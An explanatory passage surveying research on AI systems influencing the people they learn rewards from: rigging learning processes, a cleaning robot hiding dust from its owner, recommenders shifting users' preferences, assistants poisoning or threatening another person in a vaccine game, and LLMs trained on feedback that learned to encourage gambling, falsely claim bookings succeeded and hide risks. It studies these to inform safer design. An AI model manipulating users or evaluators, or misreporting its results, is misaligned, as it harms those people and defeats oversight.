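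An agent that chooses which options people compare can steer the learned reward function even if it keeps every user and asks everyone. In the earlier example with replies A, B and C, producing C more often makes a pooled reward model rank B above A, so an agent that finds B easier to provide has a reason to produce more of C. Developers can block this by fixing the mix of comparisons beforehand, or by reweighting the answers to match a fixed mix.

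Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that rewording a question can change people's answers. An agent free to reword its own questions could therefore choose the wording that produces the answers it scores best on.

What the agent tells people can also make a safe process riggable. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* gives the example of a bot that lets users in if they type the right password. ("Wireheading" means an agent taking control of its own reward signal.) The bot can ask users for the password without rigging the process. But if it can also tell them the password, it does best by telling everyone and then letting them in.

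### What the definitions leave out

A process can be uninfluenceable and still reward the agent for manipulating people. In an example from a reader's comment on *Learning and manipulating learning*, the reward is fixed from the start as how much the human teacher smiles. Nothing the agent does can change that reward function, so the process meets both definitions. But the agent can get more reward by injecting the teacher with a drug that causes smiling. The commenter concludes that the definitions need further conditions that treat the teacher's state of mind separately from the rest of the environment.

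This objection is correct. The definitions protect the link between people's answers and the learned reward, but not the people themselves, and they don't test whether the learned reward is good. An uninfluenceable process also leaves the agent with a reason to gather information, possibly by means people would object to, such as reading their private messages.

The other difficulty is letting people correct the learning process. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Suppose a homeowner can change a cleaning robot's goal whenever she dislikes the result. If the robot can predict that she will set a harder goal once she sees dust under the sofa, it does better by hiding the dust. To make the process uninfluenceable, its designers would have to decide in advance how her reactions count, including reactions to problems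 nobody foresaw. They would also have to define terms such as "asking" precisely enough that the robot could not satisfy them in an unintended way. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromises that are "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and to change while they run.

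## People whose preferences change under the agent's influence

A cleaning robot could hide dust from its owner, which would leave her standards unchanged, or persuade her that a little dust does no harm. If it persuaded her, she would truthfully say that she is satisfied, and a method that learns from her answers would learn the correct reward function for her new preferences. Whether the robot served her well would depend on whether we judge it by her old standards or her new ones.

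Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe such cases with a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process has one reward function. This one has a reward function R_θ for each *cognitive state* θ that the person could be in. The cognitive state covers everything about her that affects how she rates an outcome, including her tastes, beliefs and mood. The dynamics now describe the person as well as the world:

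T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability that action a, taken in state s while the person is in cognitive state θ, leads to state s′ and cognitive state θ′.

Each reward function can rate any step, including steps that take place while the person is in a different cognitive state. A sober person can have firm views about what her assistant should let her buy when she is drunk. One step can therefore have several ratings, and the model does not specify which the agent should maximise.

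### Bob and the conspiracy videos

In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a believer by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original views. With his original views, Bob rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100, and as a believer he rates it at 100. Each rating applies regardless of which views he would hold when shown them.

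Suppose that original Bob rates a step in which the system does nothing at 10, and that the system adds up the ratings Bob gives at the time. (A recommender system trained to collect clicks over a long period does roughly this.) The totals are:

| Number of steps | Do nothing throughout | Show conspiracy theories throughout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | −100 + 100 = 0 |
| 3 | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |

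With one or two steps, the system does best to leave Bob alone. With three, it does best to turn him into a believer, and the advantage of doing so grows by 90 with each further step. Bob would rate the three-step plan at −300 by his original reward function and at 300 by the one he has as a believer. No policy is best by both reward functions, a situation Carroll and colleagues call *normatively ambiguous*.

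Carroll and colleagues argue that treating Bob's views as a fact about the world, and so as part of the state of an ordinary Markov decision process, hides the choice of reward but doesn't remove it. The process still needs one number for each step. If that number is the rating Bob gives at the time, the result is the table above. Otherwise, someone has to specify a different number. Once a designer has chosen, the problem can always be written as an ordinary process, for instance by storing the whole history in the state and giving all the reward at the end.

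The rewards and dynamics alone can't settle the choice either. Suppose Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, but she doesn't want it to. Once she has energy, she wants the nudges, including at times when she is tired. Her case has the same mathematical structure as Bob's, so any rule that uses only the rewards and dynamics must treat them alike. Yet many people would approve of nudging Diana and disapprove of converting Bob. A fuller description might distinguish the two cases, but it would have to include whatever makes one kind of influence acceptable and the other not.

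### Influence compared with doing nothing

To say that an agent has influenced someone, we need to know how she would have changed otherwise. Carroll and colleagues compare each policy with one that always does nothing. The probabilities of her possible sequences of cognitive states under the do-nothing policy make up her *natural reward evolution*. A policy influences her if it gives those sequences different probabilities.

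An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every policy that is optimal under it influences the person:

P(sequence of cognitive states | π*) ≠ P(sequence of cognitive states | do nothing), for every optimal policy π*

An influence incentive exists only if every optimal policy influences the person. If Bob rated inaction at 0 instead of 10, both two-step plans would total 0, so one optimal policy would leave him alone and there would be no influence incentive. With three steps, every optimal policy would make him a believer, so the incentive would exist.

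This definition also covers side effects. Suppose an objective rewards an agent only for acting randomly, and random actions happen to change people's tastes. The agent gains nothing from the change, but optimising the objective reliably produces it, so under this definition the agent has an incentive to change people's tastes. Under some earlier definitions it would not, because they require that changing the person be a means to more reward.

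The definition does not separate bad influence from good influence, such as that of a successful mathematics tutor who changes what a pupil enjoys and believes. The definition also needs a clear meaning for "doing nothing", which a recommender system lacks because it has to show something. Researchers have compared recommenders with a newest-first feed, random recommendations and having no platform at all, and these baselines can give different answers.

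### What a shorter horizon removes and what it adds

Bob's case suggests the simple remedy of training systems to look only a step or two ahead. This removes influence in two ways. An agent trained over fewer than N steps can't learn a form of influence that takes N steps. And when influence lowers reward at first, a short horizon may end before the gains arrive, as it does for Bob.

A short horizon can also create influence that a longer one would prevent. Clickbait is the standard example. Suppose a trusting user rates a misleading headline at 3 when she clicks on it and ordinary news at 2. After one piece of clickbait she permanently distrusts the service, and rates news at 1 and clickbait at 0. A system that looks one visit ahead picks clickbait, because 3 is more than 2. Even if it shows only news after that, it collects 3 + 9 × 1 = 12 over ten visits, while showing news every time would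 collect 10 × 2 = 20.

A system that plans two visits ahead shows news, because news followed by clickbait is worth 5 and clickbait followed by news is worth 4. If it replans at each visit, it faces the same comparison every time and keeps showing news, for a total of 20. A system that plans for exactly ten visits shows clickbait on the last one, when there is no future trust to lose. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

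Lengthening the horizon can itself create an incentive to influence people. Carroll and colleagues prove this for cases with two cognitive states, no randomness, and an irreversible change. In these cases, the agent may be able to collect a higher long-run average reward per step after changing the person, by the changed person's ratings, than it can while leaving her as she is, by her original ratings. If so, adding up the ratings people give at the time creates an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon.

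The proof works because the penalty for influencing Bob occurs once, while the gain recurs. A change that loses 1,000 points and then brings one extra point per step breaks even after about 1,000 steps. A larger penalty only requires a longer horizon, so a long enough horizon would outweigh any fixed penalty that original Bob assigned to the change, however large.

Between these extremes, influence can be worthwhile at some horizons but not at shorter or longer ones. In one constructed example, doing nothing earns 1 per step, while influence earns −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7, falling by one each step. Influence is the better plan only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. When several kinds of influence are possible, changing the horizon may remove one kind and introduce another. For example, a horizon long enough to discourage clickbait may also be long enough for a system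 to learn to make users addicted.

It can also be hard to tell what a system's horizon is. Around 2016, YouTube picked each video according to how much the user would watch in the whole session. It chose one video at a time, but each prediction depended on everything that would happen later in the session. If the company repeatedly deploys such a system, records how long people watch and retrains the predictor, each deployment improves on the policy that produced the last batch of records. One of the standard methods for long-horizon reinforcement learning works the same way. Carroll and colleagues show that, with accurate predictions and stable users, the system converges to the policy that plans over the full session. Real recommenders meet these conditions imperfectly, and nobody has measured how much that weakens the effect.

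### Eight ways to choose the judge

If no horizon is safe, a designer has to choose directly whose ratings count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives on several small examples. Besides the Bob, Diana and clickbait examples, they adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man named Derek has one great ambition, to be a poet, although it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but an assistant could motivate him to. Once he is a poet, he dislikes the life and rates each further step of it at −10.

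This table shows what an agent does under each objective when people start out as described:

| Objective | Whose rating counts | Bob | Derek | Clickbait | Diana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time | The person at each step | Converts him | Leaves him alone | News, then clickbait at the last step | Nudges |
| Final | The person at the end | Converts him | Pushes him until the last step | News | Nudges |
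| Initial | The person at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him | Clickbait | Leaves her alone |
| Natural shifts | The person as she would have been without the agent | Leaves him alone | Pushes him | Clickbait | Leaves her alone |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each step, with influence forbidden | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News | Leaves her alone |
| Myopic | The person now, one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Pushes him | Clickbait | Leaves her alone |
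| Privileged | One self that the designer picks | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
| ParetoUD | Every possible self | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News | Leaves her alone |

(The real-time results for Bob and Diana need at least three steps, and the clickbait results are for horizons of one or two.)

Bob's conversion is the obvious case against *real-time reward*, which is appealing because the person living through a moment seems the right judge of it. A less obvious case is a person whose ratings all rise by 20 points after the agent influences her. She first rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and afterwards rates them at 25 and 20, so she prefers inaction both before and after. Over two steps, inaction earns 5 + 5 = 10, while influencing her and then doing nothing earns 0 + 25 = 25. The agent therefore influences her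 against her wishes at both times, only because this raises her ratings.

A defender of real-time reward could answer that the numbers must be wrong, or that converting Bob really is best for him if they are right. This assumes that his two selves use the same scale. Original Bob could also protect himself by raising his objection in proportion to the horizon, but believer Bob could then raise his ratings in reply, and this could go on indefinitely.

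*Final reward* is based on the idea that people judge better when they have seen how things turned out. It gives the agent even more freedom, because the person it has influenced judges everything, including the influence. Converting Bob is optimal even with a single step. The agent keeps Derek writing poetry until just before the end and then lets him stop, so he is ambitious again when he judges the result. He then thinks well of the years he hated as a poet.

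Ordinary RLHF resembles this objective if we treat each word of a reply as a step, since raters judge after reading the whole reply. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why training can produce flattery or replies that hide information from the rater. If we instead treat a whole turn of conversation as a step, the same training is myopic.

Freezing the *initial reward*, which is close to two-stage learning with a fixed reward model, can still leave the agent with a reason to influence the person. If Bob starts out as a believer, the agent keeps him one and pulls him back whenever he begins to doubt. Retraining the reward model regularly may not help, because believer Bob will say again that he wants the videos. The agent can also have reason to change the preferences it serves. In Derek's case, satisfying his ambition turns him into someone who no longer has it, and the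 frozen reward gives no weight to his unhappiness afterwards.

The *natural-shifts* objective allows for growth by using the preferences the person would have developed without the agent. This is the same idea as defining the reward by what people would have said under a default policy, which makes the learning process uninfluenceable. Derek would have stayed ambitious without the assistant, so under this objective the assistant still pushes him into a life he dislikes.

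*Constrained real-time reward* forbids the agent from influencing people's preferences and, within that limit, maximises the ratings they give at the time. In most of the examples, this leaves inaction as the only permitted policy. It also rules out teaching and therapy, where changing the person is the purpose. The *myopic* objective has the agent optimise only one step ahead, and it fails on clickbait.

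A designer who is sure which self is the right judge can use *privileged reward*. One version, from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, uses what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. But no one can put a person in that condition and ask them. Choosing one of the person's actual selves instead brings back the question of which self should judge, and an agent that serves ambitious Derek still makes him miserable.

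The last objective, *ParetoUD*, gives every possible self a veto. A policy passes only if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(do nothing), for every reachable cognitive state θ

where EU_θ(π) is the expected total reward of policy π as the self in state θ would rate it. Carroll and colleagues call this *unambiguous desirability*, which supplies the "UD". Among the policies that pass, the agent must choose one that is *Pareto-efficient*, so that no other passing policy is better for one self and at least as good for the rest. The rule never compares one self's scale with another's. It permits influence when all the selves agree on it. Taylor, for instance, can't decide whether to be a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher all think that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the agent may encourage either career.

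The rule forbids the nudges, though, because tired Diana objects to them, and in many settings it allows only inaction. It also gives a veto to selves who may never exist. Suppose an assistant could offer original Bob a course on checking sources, and believer Bob would hate it. The rule forbids the course as long as some policy of the agent could turn Bob into a believer, even if nobody intends to use that policy. An agent with more power to change people therefore faces more vetoes.

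These are small invented examples, and Carroll and colleagues assume that the agent already knows every reward function and how people change. The examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice.

### One person's selves and different people

Choosing among a person's selves raises some of the same difficulties as choosing among residents who disagree about traffic lights. There is no common scale for comparing Derek's ambition with his later unhappiness, just as there is none for comparing the interests of drivers and bus passengers. ParetoUD uses an idea from bargaining theory, where a deal must leave every party at least as well off as they would be without it.

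The agent's policy affects which versions of Bob exist and how long each one lasts, whereas the mix of drivers and passengers is the same under every traffic schedule the city considers. Adding up Bob's ratings weights each version of him by the number of steps it lasts, so the policy also affects whose preferences count most. If the system leaves Bob alone for three steps, the original Bob supplies all three ratings. If it shows him conspiracy theories, the Bob who believes them supplies two of the three.

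For this reason, the rules for combining different people's rewards can't simply be reused. Carroll and colleagues briefly considered applying rules such as max-min and the Nash product to one person's selves at different times, but saw no sign that these rules would influence people more acceptably than the eight objectives they had analyzed. They also point to work on collective decisions over time, in which the best rule can begin with choices that everybody dislikes if those choices bring people's later preferences into agreement.

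The members of a group can also express their disagreement at one time, but most of a person's possible selves can't be asked. Carroll and colleagues suggest using other people as substitutes, such as asking people who already believe in order to learn what Bob would want as a believer. The procedure groups people by cognitive state, learns one reward function for each group, and estimates the dynamics from records of how people moved between states. This requires that different people can be in the same cognitive state, and that people in the same state respond to the same action in the same way, an assumption called *shared preference dynamics*.

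### Estimating and penalising shifts in a recommender

An earlier study tried to measure influence before it happens. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, predict how a proposed recommender would change its users, using only records of what earlier recommenders showed and what people chose. The method has three steps:

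1. Train a neural network to read a user's history and estimate her current preferences. A fixed formula, much like the one that links rewards to actions in IRL, turns those preferences into predicted choices. Training adjusts the network until it predicts her real choices well.
2. Simulate the proposed recommender. It offers items, the network predicts a choice, and the choice joins the history. Repeating this shows where the user's preferences would go.
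3. Score the items she chooses in three ways: by the preferences she has at the time, by her initial preferences, and by the preferences she would have developed with random recommendations.

The third score uses the preferences a user would have after random recommendations as a stand-in for natural change. If a user now rates football clips at 8 but would have rated them at 3 after random recommendations, the penalty is 5. Training a recommender on the sum of the three scores rewards it for engagement but discourages it from moving people's preferences far from either baseline.

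The researchers tested this on simulated users whose preferences were directions on a circle. Most started near 130 degrees. Users with preferences near 80 degrees chose more consistently, and those near 270 much more consistently. A recommender could therefore collect the most engagement by moving users to 270. Random recommendations left preferences spread out, with a drift towards 80. A recommender trained for long-term engagement concentrated them on the opposite side of the circle, and one trained only for immediate engagement did the same to a lesser degree.

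These are the average totals, for recommenders trained directly on the simulated users:

| Recommender | Engagement at the time | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Immediate, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

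Without a penalty, the long-term recommender had the highest engagement, but its choices had slightly negative value when judged by its users' earlier preferences. The penalty made that value positive and cut engagement by 30%. The paper describes this loss as slight, but a company that earns money from engagement might disagree. The rise in the sum is less informative, because the penalised systems were trained to maximise it.

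A company could not safely experiment on its users in this way, so the researchers also trained recommenders against the learned network. The penalised long-term system still did far better than the unpenalised one, with a true sum of 15.52 against 3.36. The network estimated 15.15 and 7.17, so it ranked the two correctly but gave the harmful recommender more than twice its true score. Carroll and colleagues add that they set up the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and that real people's preferences probably change in more complicated ways.

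### One model of change for all users

The 2022 study fits a single network to all users' histories. The simulated users all follow the same rule of preference change, with the flexibility parameter set to 0.9, and differ only in their starting preferences and in what happens to them. The experiment therefore can't show how well the method works when some people are much easier to sway than others.

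Suppose that a sensational video gives 5 out of 100 users an 80% chance of a lasting shift in preferences, and gives the other 95 a 2% chance. The average chance is 5.9%. A model that applies this average to everyone correctly predicts that about six people will shift after one video, but not that about four of them will be among the five most susceptible users.

Averaging the users changes the recommender's decision. If the video is worth 1 point of engagement and the penalty for a shift is 10, showing it to the average user is worth 1 − 0.59 = 0.41, so the recommender shows it to everybody. With separate figures, showing it is worth 0.8 for each of the 95 and −7 for each of the five, so the recommender should withhold it from the five. The average model also gets the total wrong after ten videos, predicting 46 shifts when the true figure is about 22, including all five of the easily swayed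 users.

The assumption can still hold if susceptibility is counted as part of the cognitive state. Two people who react differently to the same video are then in different states, and everyone in the same state changes in the same way. But the system must be able to recognise these states, which Carroll and colleagues list as a separate assumption in their 2024 paper.

A network that reads users' histories could in principle recognise those who are easily swayed, provided that its training data contain enough of them. Before the first video, each user has a 5% chance of being easily swayed. If a user's preferences shift after that video, the chance rises to 68%. If earlier records hold no other clue, the recommender can identify the users it should have protected only after influencing them.

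## Influencing one person to change what another agent learns

An assistant can also gain by influencing someone it doesn't serve. Suppose Maya and Tom each have an assistant that learns what its own person wants by watching both people, and each assistant's work affects both of them. Maya's assistant would do better if Tom's assistant had a more convenient goal. Tom's assistant learns its goal from Tom, so Maya's assistant has a reason to interfere with Tom. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022) introduced this problem in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*. In the multi-principal assistance games of Fickinger and colleagues, by contrast, one robot serves everybody and the people mislead it.

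### Incentives in a diagram with several agents

Ward and colleagues draw the situation as an *influence diagram*, a network of decisions, rewards and facts about the world. An arrow into a decision means the agent observes what the arrow starts from before deciding. Any other arrow means one thing affects another. When there are several agents, each decision and reward belongs to one of them.

The diagram has an arrow from Maya's preferences to what she says but none to her assistant's decision, so the assistant has to infer her preferences. The trouble comes from a longer path, in which what Maya's assistant does to Tom affects what he says, which affects what his assistant does, which affects Maya's reward. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proved that, in diagrams with a single decision, an agent can have a reason to control something only if a path runs from its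 decision through that thing to its reward. If such a path exists, whether the agent has that reason depends on the payoffs.

In a 2021 talk, Ward defined a manipulation incentive using only such paths. By that definition, Maya's assistant has one even if interfering with Tom never helps it. A longer post by Ward (2022), with the same title as the paper, uses a definition based on *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. At an equilibrium, an agent has an influence incentive over a variable if following a non-optimal policy would have changed that variable, whichever optimal responses the other agents chose.

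Ward's definition counts side effects, as does the definition by Carroll and colleagues, which compares an agent's best policies with doing nothing. Ward's compares them with a worse policy, so it doesn't need to define "doing nothing". The two definitions can give different results. Suppose Maya's assistant could poison Tom but does best by leaving him alone. It has no influence incentive under Carroll and colleagues' definition, but it seems to have one under Ward's, because Tom would have behaved differently under the worse policy of poisoning him.

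Ward states the definition in words and doesn't specify whether one non-optimal policy is enough. Requiring every non-optimal policy to make a difference would not work either. If poisoning Tom is the best policy, then poisoning him and also wasting half of Maya's supplies is a worse policy with the same effect on Tom.

Ward calls an influence incentive over another agent's action a *manipulation incentive* if the influence leaves that agent worse off, and a *cooperation incentive* if it leaves that agent better off. The labels depend on the result, not the method, so a lie that happens to help Tom counts as cooperation.

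*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) sets out a definition of intention by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner that would exclude side effects. Under this definition, an agent intends an influence if it would not mind choosing another policy were the same effect guaranteed anyway. Maya's assistant would not use the poison if Tom were certain to stay silent, so it intends to silence him.

### The vaccine game

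In Ward and colleagues' example, two people want different mixes of two vaccines. Each person has a weight x between 0 and 1 on vaccine 1, and their reward is

x × (doses of vaccine 1) + (1 − x) × (doses of vaccine 2)

The assistants can make either 90 doses of one vaccine or 50 of each. An even split is worth 50 points to everybody. The value of 90 doses of vaccine 1 depends on x:

| Weight on vaccine 1 | 90 doses of vaccine 1 | 50 doses of each |
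| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 22.5 | 50 |
| 0.55 | 49.5 | 50 |
| 0.6 | 54 | 50 |
| 0.75 | 67.5 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 81 | 50 |

The break-even weight is 5/9, or about 0.556.

In the version in Ward's post, Maya's assistant can poison Tom so that he gives no feedback. For illustration, add these rules, which are not Ward's:

- Each person asks for one vaccine. If the requests match, the assistants make 90 doses of it. If they differ, the assistants settle on 50 of each.
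- Maya asks for vaccine 1. Her assistant can then silence Tom before he speaks, at a cost of c points.
- An assistant that hears nothing from its own person goes along with the other assistant's plan.

If Tom would have asked for vaccine 1, silencing him changes nothing. If he would have asked for vaccine 2, silencing him replaces the even split with 90 doses of vaccine 1. The expected gain is therefore

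q × (90x̂ − 50) − c

where q is the chance that Tom would ask for vaccine 2, and x̂ is the weight that the assistant would expect Maya to have if it knew that he would.

Suppose the assistant knows only that Maya prefers vaccine 1, and thinks her weight is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 1. If Tom's preferences are unrelated to hers, x̂ is 0.75. If he is equally likely to ask for either vaccine, the gain from silencing him is 0.5 × 17.5 − c, where c is the points lost by doing so. The gain is positive whenever c is less than 8.75. If Tom's weight is 0.25, silencing him leaves him with 22.5 points instead of 50, so this is a manipulation incentive.

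Influence can also help Tom. Suppose his weight is 0.75, but he mixes up the names and asks for vaccine 2. If Maya's assistant corrects him, he gets 67.5 points instead of 50, so the assistant has a cooperation incentive. But poisoning him would also give him 67.5 points, because the reward depends only on doses, so under the definition that would be cooperation too.

The published paper uses a threat instead of poison. Maya's assistant commits itself to destroying all the vaccines unless Tom hides his preference. If Tom's weight is 0.25, he gets 22.5 points by giving in and none by refusing, so he gives in. But carrying out the threat would also leave Maya with nothing, so it works only if Tom believes it. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) describes stricter kinds of equilibrium that rule out threats an agent would not carry out. To make the threat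 credible, the assistant therefore needs a way to bind itself to carrying it out. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that the assistants most successful for their own users may be those that commit "the *fastest* and the *hardest*".

### Assuming that people want similar things

Ward and colleagues' remedy is a *shared value prior*, an assumption that everyone's reward functions are similar. Noothigattu and colleagues made a similar assumption about teachers in order to learn from them. Here it is intended to make Tom's honest answer more useful to Maya's assistant than his silence.

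In the vaccine game, Maya's and Tom's weights are assumed to differ by less than 1/18. If Maya asks for vaccine 1, her weight is above 1/2. If Tom would ask for vaccine 2, his weight is below 1/2, so hers must be below 1/2 + 1/18 = 5/9, the break-even weight. The even split is then better for Maya as well. Tom's request shows that Maya is nearly indifferent, which can't be inferred from her request alone, so silencing him can only lose points, even if there is no penalty for doing so.

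The remedy changes the expected payoffs but leaves every arrow in the diagram in place. Everitt and colleagues say that their diagrams cannot be used to compare the strength of incentives, so only a calculation like this one can show whether the remedy works.

### When the remedy fails

The researcher Rohin Shah objected in a comment on the post that the benefit is temporary. Once Maya's assistant has learned all it can about her reward, it no longer needs Tom's answers and can start manipulating him. Ward agreed that this is a problem and suggested keeping the assistant uncertain for longer, for example by modelling people as unsure of their own rewards or as changing over time.

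The better the assistant knows Maya's weight, the more reason it can have to silence Tom. Suppose the assumed limit on the difference between their weights is 0.15 instead of 1/18, and all pairs of weights within the limit are equally likely. While the assistant knows only that Maya prefers vaccine 1, x̂ is 0.55, so silencing Tom when he disagrees would lose her half a point. If the assistant then learns that her weight is exactly 0.6, Tom's weight must be between 0.45 and 0.75, so there is a one-in-six chance that he will ask for vaccine 2. Silencing him would gain her 4 points in that case, or about 0.67 on average.

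With a limit of 1/18, the protection never fades in this game, but only because this strict assumption rules out any serious conflict between Maya and Tom. If the assistant learns that Maya's weight is 0.9, it becomes certain that Tom also wants vaccine 1, so it expects to gain nothing by silencing him.

That belief may be false. Suppose Maya's weight is 0.9 and Tom's is 0.1. When they ask for different vaccines, her assistant wrongly concludes that she hardly cares which one she gets. If the assistant alone decided what to make next, it would choose the even split, worth 50 to her instead of 81. If it later learned both weights, it would have to drop the assumption. Silencing Tom would then be worth 31 points before subtracting any downsides, so the remedy fails in the case where Tom has most to lose.

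A false starting belief can also be hard for a person to correct. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives a block-building example in which a robot that uses ordinary IRL starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape and builds that shape whatever the person does. A robot that assumes the person chose her move to inform it can learn the right shape after one move.

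Influence can also be worth more than information even when the belief is true. With a limit of 0.3, Tom's request for vaccine 2 lowers the assistant's estimate of Maya's weight from about 0.72 to 0.6. At that weight, 90 doses of vaccine 1 are still worth 54 points to her, so she gains 4 points if a Tom who disagrees is silenced. Such a Tom has an average weight of 0.4 and loses an average of 14 points.

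Ward and colleagues list two further drawbacks. An assistant that values Tom's information may interrogate him to get as much as possible. Manipulation can also be informative, since whether Tom gives in to a threat reveals something about what he wants.

They also argue that designers have a selfish reason to adopt the assumption, because an assistant learns more about its own person if it can learn from everyone. In the vaccine game, however, the assumption protects Tom when Maya's assistant makes it, but leaves him easier to exploit when only his own assistant does. If Tom's assistant knows nothing about his weight, it expects 45 points from 90 doses of vaccine 1 and 50 from the even split, so it does better by holding out for the split. If it assumes that Tom is like Maya, and hears only Maya, it expects about 67 points from her plan and agrees to it.

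For a recommender that might manipulate its users' opinions, Everitt and colleagues suggest a different kind of remedy, which is to reward it for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original preferences. The recommender then gains nothing by changing those preferences. Designers could similarly use Armstrong and colleagues' counterfactual method to score Maya's assistant as if Tom had spoken freely, which would not require a belief that people are alike.

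### What a manipulated person's behaviour reveals

Manipulation also harms anyone else who is trying to learn from Tom. Ward proves that nobody can learn anything about a target's reward function from the target's behaviour if the manipulator has full control over that behaviour and doesn't care which targets behave in which way. Under these conditions, the target behaves the same way whatever its reward function is. For example, if Maya's assistant silences Tom whatever he prefers, his silence is no evidence of his preferences.

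The proof is short because the second premise nearly states the conclusion. It also conflates not caring who does what with treating everyone the same. A manipulator that doesn't care could still, for instance, push each person towards whatever is easiest for them.

In the vaccine game, Maya's assistant does care which vaccine Tom would ask for. Silencing him has a downside, and no benefit if he agrees with Maya, so an assistant that can predict his request will silence him only if he would ask for vaccine 2. An observer who knows this can infer from Tom's silence what he wanted. If Tom's assistant can infer this too, it will hold out for the even split, and silencing him will have achieved nothing. Ward notes that behaviour can be informative without the second premise if the observer knows how the manipulator treats different targets.

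In an example from *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023), manipulation makes a person name a wrong option out of three, in a predictable way. An agent that knows the pattern can work out the person's true preference, but one that assumes the wrong pattern does worse than it would by shutting down.

Most manipulators also could not satisfy the first premise, complete control. Suppose an observer thinks that Tom is equally likely to prefer either vaccine, and that half the time manipulation makes him ask for vaccine 1 regardless of his preference. If he asks for vaccine 1, the observer's probability that he prefers it rises from 50% to 67%. If he asks for vaccine 2, the observer can be certain that he prefers it.

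The same calculation applies if the observer thinks there is a 50% chance that someone has complete control over Tom. Ward remarks that merely not knowing whether manipulation is taking place makes the reward unidentifiable. That is too strong if the observer can put a probability below 100% on manipulation, because Tom's behaviour is then still evidence, though weaker.

### Later work

Later research on assistance games has largely kept to one person and one assistant. *AssistanceZero* (2025), which improves the methods for solving such games, uses this setting, as do *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's work on a block-building robot. *TASRA* (2023), a survey of large-scale risks from AI, also defines an assistance game as a two-player game, and notes that the simplest form does not deal with technology that changes what its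 user wants. Ward and colleagues later used diagrams with several agents to study deception, but their case for the shared value prior is still based on the vaccine game, a worked example with no trained agents.

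## Experiments and incidents in which models influenced their evaluators

Since 2024, researchers have trained language models on feedback that a model can win by misleading people, and OpenAI has withdrawn a chatbot update that went wrong in a similar way. Cases like these can support three different claims:

- *The objective rewarded influence.* Misleading or changing evaluators earned a higher score than honest work did.
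- *The model learned it.* The model influenced evaluators more after training than before.
- *The model aimed at it.* The model acted as it did because of the effect it expected on the evaluator, and not out of a habit that happened to score well.

A model that writes long replies because raters like them has learned something about what scores well, but it need not represent raters or their approval.

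### Training a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot from Meta with 8 billion parameters that already had safety training. They then repeated four steps:

1. The chatbot talks with thousands of simulated users.
2. Another language model takes the user's point of view and rates each reply from 1 to 10.
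3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up, and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. Training makes replies like those in the thumbs-up conversations more probable and replies like those in the thumbs-down conversations less probable. The method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, needs only a label for each reply, not comparisons between pairs.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations for the conversations, which covered four settings:

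| Setting | Why bad replies scored well | What the chatbot learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Therapy | Users want support for a harmful habit, such as gambling, and rate support highly | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, users can't see this, and they dislike hearing about it | To claim success, talk users out of booking, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
| Advice | Users are unsure whether to try something harmful, and those who do so enjoy it and give higher ratings | To leave out the risks |
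| Politics | Users like agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

At the start of training, the chatbot behaved well except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit was thinking of taking medicine from work and selling it. The trained chatbot praised the plan, advised her on how to hide it, and told her, "You're not stealing, you're just borrowing against your future winnings." Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful under the same training.

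The researchers set up the simulated users to like harmful replies, so the objective rewarded influence. It was less obvious that training would find those replies, because the starting model rarely produced them and the method explores only through random variation between replies. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a safety-trained model can learn such behaviour quickly when feedback favours it.

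### When only 2% of users are gameable

Feedback is *gameable* if a model can make it positive by means the person would not endorse. Every user in the booking setting gives gameable feedback, because none of them can see that the tool failed. It is less plausible that every therapy user would reward a chatbot for encouraging an addiction, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of users who do and don't give gameable feedback.

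The chatbot received notes about each user, presented as its memory of earlier conversations. The notes for gameable users included a trait suggesting that the person was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the notes for other users suggested independence. Gameable users rewarded the chatbot for validating them, and the others rewarded sound advice.

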